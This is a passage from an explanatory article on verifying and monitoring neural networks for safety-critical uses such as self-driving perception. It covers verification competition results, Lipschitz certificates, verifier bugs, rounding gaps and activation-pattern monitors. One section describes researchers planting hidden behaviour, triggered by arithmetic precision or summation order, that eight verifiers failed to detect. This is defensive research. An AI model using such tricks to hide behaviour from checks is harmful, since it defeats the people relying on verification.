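| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image network | 3.6 million | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 image network | 138 million | 100% |

The original researchers needed between seconds and days for each ACAS Xu problem and did not finish some. In 2025, three tools each solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

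The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 test had only 18 problems, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel. The vision transformers were much smaller, but their problems allowed a change to every pixel, and transformers contain functions that are harder to bound than a ReLU. For the transformer and CIFAR-100 tests, the organisers also removed problems that a simple method could solve. So these percentages don't estimate the share of ordinary pictures for which a proof is possible.

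A test more relevant to driving used a simplified object detector on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN solved 84.7% of these problems. The property required only that at least one predicted box still identified the same object, so a detector could satisfy it while no longer detecting other people in the scene. Pictures from a car's camera also have over a thousand times as many pixels.

Some faster methods scale better by using a single limit on how quickly the output can change. This limit, *L*, is called a *Lipschitz constant*. If the winning score leads another by a margin *m*, no change of length ε or less can reverse their order as long as

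$$m > L\,\varepsilon$$

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that such a check takes milliseconds per input and cites recent work that applied it to models with billions of weights. The usual way to calculate *L* is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change, then multiply these factors together. In the four-point network, they are √2 and 2, so *L* is about 2.83. The output at (1, 0) is 0.5, and the method proves that it stays positive for changes shorter than 0.5/2.83, or about 0.18. The true limit is about 0.35. Like interval analysis, the method gives up some precision for speed.

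Verification tools can contain bugs too. SoundnessBench, one test in the 2025 competition, consisted of 50 properties that were all false by design, so its designers treat any reported proof as a sign of a likely bug in the tool. Kaulen and colleagues list 12 such proofs from the tool NeuralSAT and 18 from CORA. Developers who rely on a proof should therefore check the result with a second tool, or have the first tool produce a proof that a separate program can verify.

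### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Most verification tools analyse a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but the program running in a car rounds its results. In the 2025 competition, some inputs that violated a property on one computer did not violate it on another, because the two computers rounded differently.

The organisers therefore scored the results twice. When they required an exact violation, a tool called NNV led the CIFAR-100 test with 190 of 200 problems solved. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they counted 19 of its answers as wrong, and its score for the test fell to zero.

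Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, deliberately exploited this gap. They added units to a digit classifier that calculate a sum such as

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

This sum gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic when added from left to right. The researchers used the result to switch on hidden behaviour. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another network's behaviour depended on the order of addition. On a GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

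The researchers then checked five such networks with eight established verifiers. All eight detected the hidden behaviour that depended on batch size, but none detected the kind that depended on precision or the one that required a very unusual order of addition. None of the eight software and hardware combinations they tried triggered this last behaviour, but a verifier said to cover every deployment should still have found it.

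These were traps, so they do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Murray's results suggest that it seldom does. He searched for pictures that would disprove the certificates of three normally trained image networks at the usual limits and found none. He then added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A verifier based on exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures, and Murray's search disproved 24 of those certificates. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, it disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers could be higher because the search was not exhaustive.

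Developers can close the gap in two ways. They can make the verifier use the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the program in the car. Szász and colleagues consider this sound if the program always calculates in the same order. Or they can include an allowance for rounding in the proof. Murray's certifier does this, and it rejected every certificate that his search had disproved. It reduces accuracy only slightly on most of his networks, but so far it covers only simple layered networks. He checked the theory behind it with a proof assistant, but wrote the certifier itself as a separate, unverified program.

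None of this protects against a chip that breaks after the proof. The proof then describes a function that the car no longer computes.

### Comparing activation patterns with the training data

Proofs and tests happen before release, while an *activation monitor* works when the system is in use. It is based on the idea that a network is less reliable when its units respond in a combination that never occurred on the training data. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) gives the example of a network that classifies a scooter as a car. The network may do so with high confidence, but the pattern of active units matches none of the patterns produced by the training pictures of cars.

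To build the monitor, the developers run the training pictures through the finished network once more. For each picture that the network classifies correctly, they record which ReLU units in a late layer are active, writing 1 for a positive output and 0 otherwise. In the four-point network, with the units in the order ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y), ReLU(−y), the examples give these patterns:

| Example | Label | Pattern |
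|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | positive | 1000 |
| (−1, 0) | positive | 0100 |
| (0, 1) | negative | 0010 |
| (0, −1) | negative | 0001 |

A large data set can produce many patterns. The toolbox stores them in a *binary decision diagram*, a graph of yes-or-no questions about one unit after another. Patterns with a common ending can share part of the graph, which saves memory. To look up a new pattern, the monitor follows one path with at most one step per unit. In practice, a diagram can handle about 200 units. For larger layers, developers can monitor just the units that most influence the output.

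The simplest monitor keeps one list for all classes. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka keep a separate list for each class and compare a new pattern only with the list for the network's answer. Suppose the developers intended b = +0.5, but training produced b = −0.5. The two kinds of monitor then give these results:

| Input | Pattern | Output | Is the sign wrong? | Warning from one list | Warning from separate lists |
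|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0000 | −0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (0.4, 0) | 1000 | −0.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| (0, 0.4) | 0010 | −0.9 | Yes | No | No |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 1010 | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |

Both monitors warn at the origin, where the pattern is new. At (0.4, 0), the answer is wrong, but the monitor with one list gives no warning because the example (1, 0) produced the same pattern. The monitor with separate lists does warn, because the network answers "negative" with a pattern it had produced only for positive examples. At (0, 0.4), both monitors miss the error. At (0.8, 0.1), both give a false alarm because two units are active together for the first time.

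Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka reduce false alarms by also accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in a few places. The number of differing places is the *Hamming distance*. If one difference is allowed, 1010 is accepted because it is one place away from 1000, and the false alarm at (0.8, 0.1) disappears. But 0000 is also one place away from a stored pattern, so the useful warning at the origin disappears too.

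### Detection and false-alarm rates

The same trade-off appeared when the researchers tested their monitor on a network for handwritten digits, which misclassified 1.19% of the test pictures. The last two columns follow from their published figures:

| Differences allowed | Pictures with a warning | Share of warnings that were errors | Errors with a warning | Correct answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
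| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

With two differences allowed, the monitor usually gives no warning, but it misses five out of six errors, and about two thirds of its warnings concern correct answers. If a car's camera took 30 pictures a second and the monitor had the same false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would give a false alarm about every eight seconds on average. The car could not brake for each one. It could respond only to several warnings in a row, but it would then react later to a real problem.

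The researchers also monitored a traffic-sign network's decisions about stop signs. With no differences allowed, 32.92% of the pictures caused a warning, which is far too many to be useful. With three allowed, 4.58% did, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those pictures. The published figures don't include the number of misclassified pictures that caused no warning.

These tests date from 2018 and used small networks on pictures much like their training data. A current driving network may have different rates, especially in conditions such as snow, so developers have to measure missed errors and false alarms for each condition the car will meet.

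Some later monitors, such as the type that *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes, store the smallest and largest value each unit reached in training. For the four-point network, every unit's range is 0 to 1. This monitor would warn at (3, 0), where one unit reaches 3, but an on-off monitor would not, because the pattern 1000 occurred in training. At the origin, all four values are zero and within range, so only the on-off monitor would warn. Using both monitors would catch both cases, but many of their false alarms would add up.

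*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) records patterns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. Developers could then treat a familiar pattern as suspicious if it had often accompanied errors. Another variant replaces the fixed threshold of zero with one based on each unit's usual values. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a team from universities and industry used such patterns to build some of the best detectors of unfamiliar inputs at the time.

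Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka emphasise that a warning from their monitor always means that no correctly classified training picture of that class produced a sufficiently similar pattern. It does not establish that the classification is wrong. A network may correctly classify a new kind of road sign that triggers a warning, and it may misclassify a picture whose pattern it has produced many times before.

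### What can set off an alarm

A warning also leaves the cause open. Suppose a device with the four-point network reports the pattern 0000 and an output of −0.5. This could have happened in at least three ways:

- The true input was (0, 0), which was missing from the training data.
- The true input was (1, 0), but a flipped sign bit changed the first unit's weight from 1 to −1, so the unit became inactive.
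- The true input was (1, 0), but a software bug passed zeros to the network in place of the measured values.

The monitor's record is identical in all three cases. A wrong camera setting can cause the same difficulty. He and colleagues simulated a camera with its contrast set too low, and the pictures looked foggy. They did not test a monitor, but one that detects unfamiliar pictures could react similarly to the wrong setting and to real fog. Monitors that check each unit's range are similar to the range supervision that engineers use against bit flips, so an extreme value could come from a damaged chip or from an input far outside the training data.

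A monitor can detect only faults that affect the values it records. If the sign bit of b flips in the four-point network, for example, the output changes but the hidden units do not, so the pattern stays the same and the monitor raises no alarm.

Investigators can separate the three cases by replaying the original measurement on a second device and in an independent program, as described earlier. If both also give 0000, the input really was unfamiliar, and the developers should check whether the network's answer was right and whether the training data need more examples like it.

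Records from the whole fleet can help investigators narrow down the cause before any replay. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest that frequent new patterns may mean the world has changed and the network needs an update. Warnings from many cars during the first snowfall would fit that explanation, although a faulty software update sent to the same cars could cause similar warnings. Repeated warnings from only one car would suggest a fault in its camera or chips.
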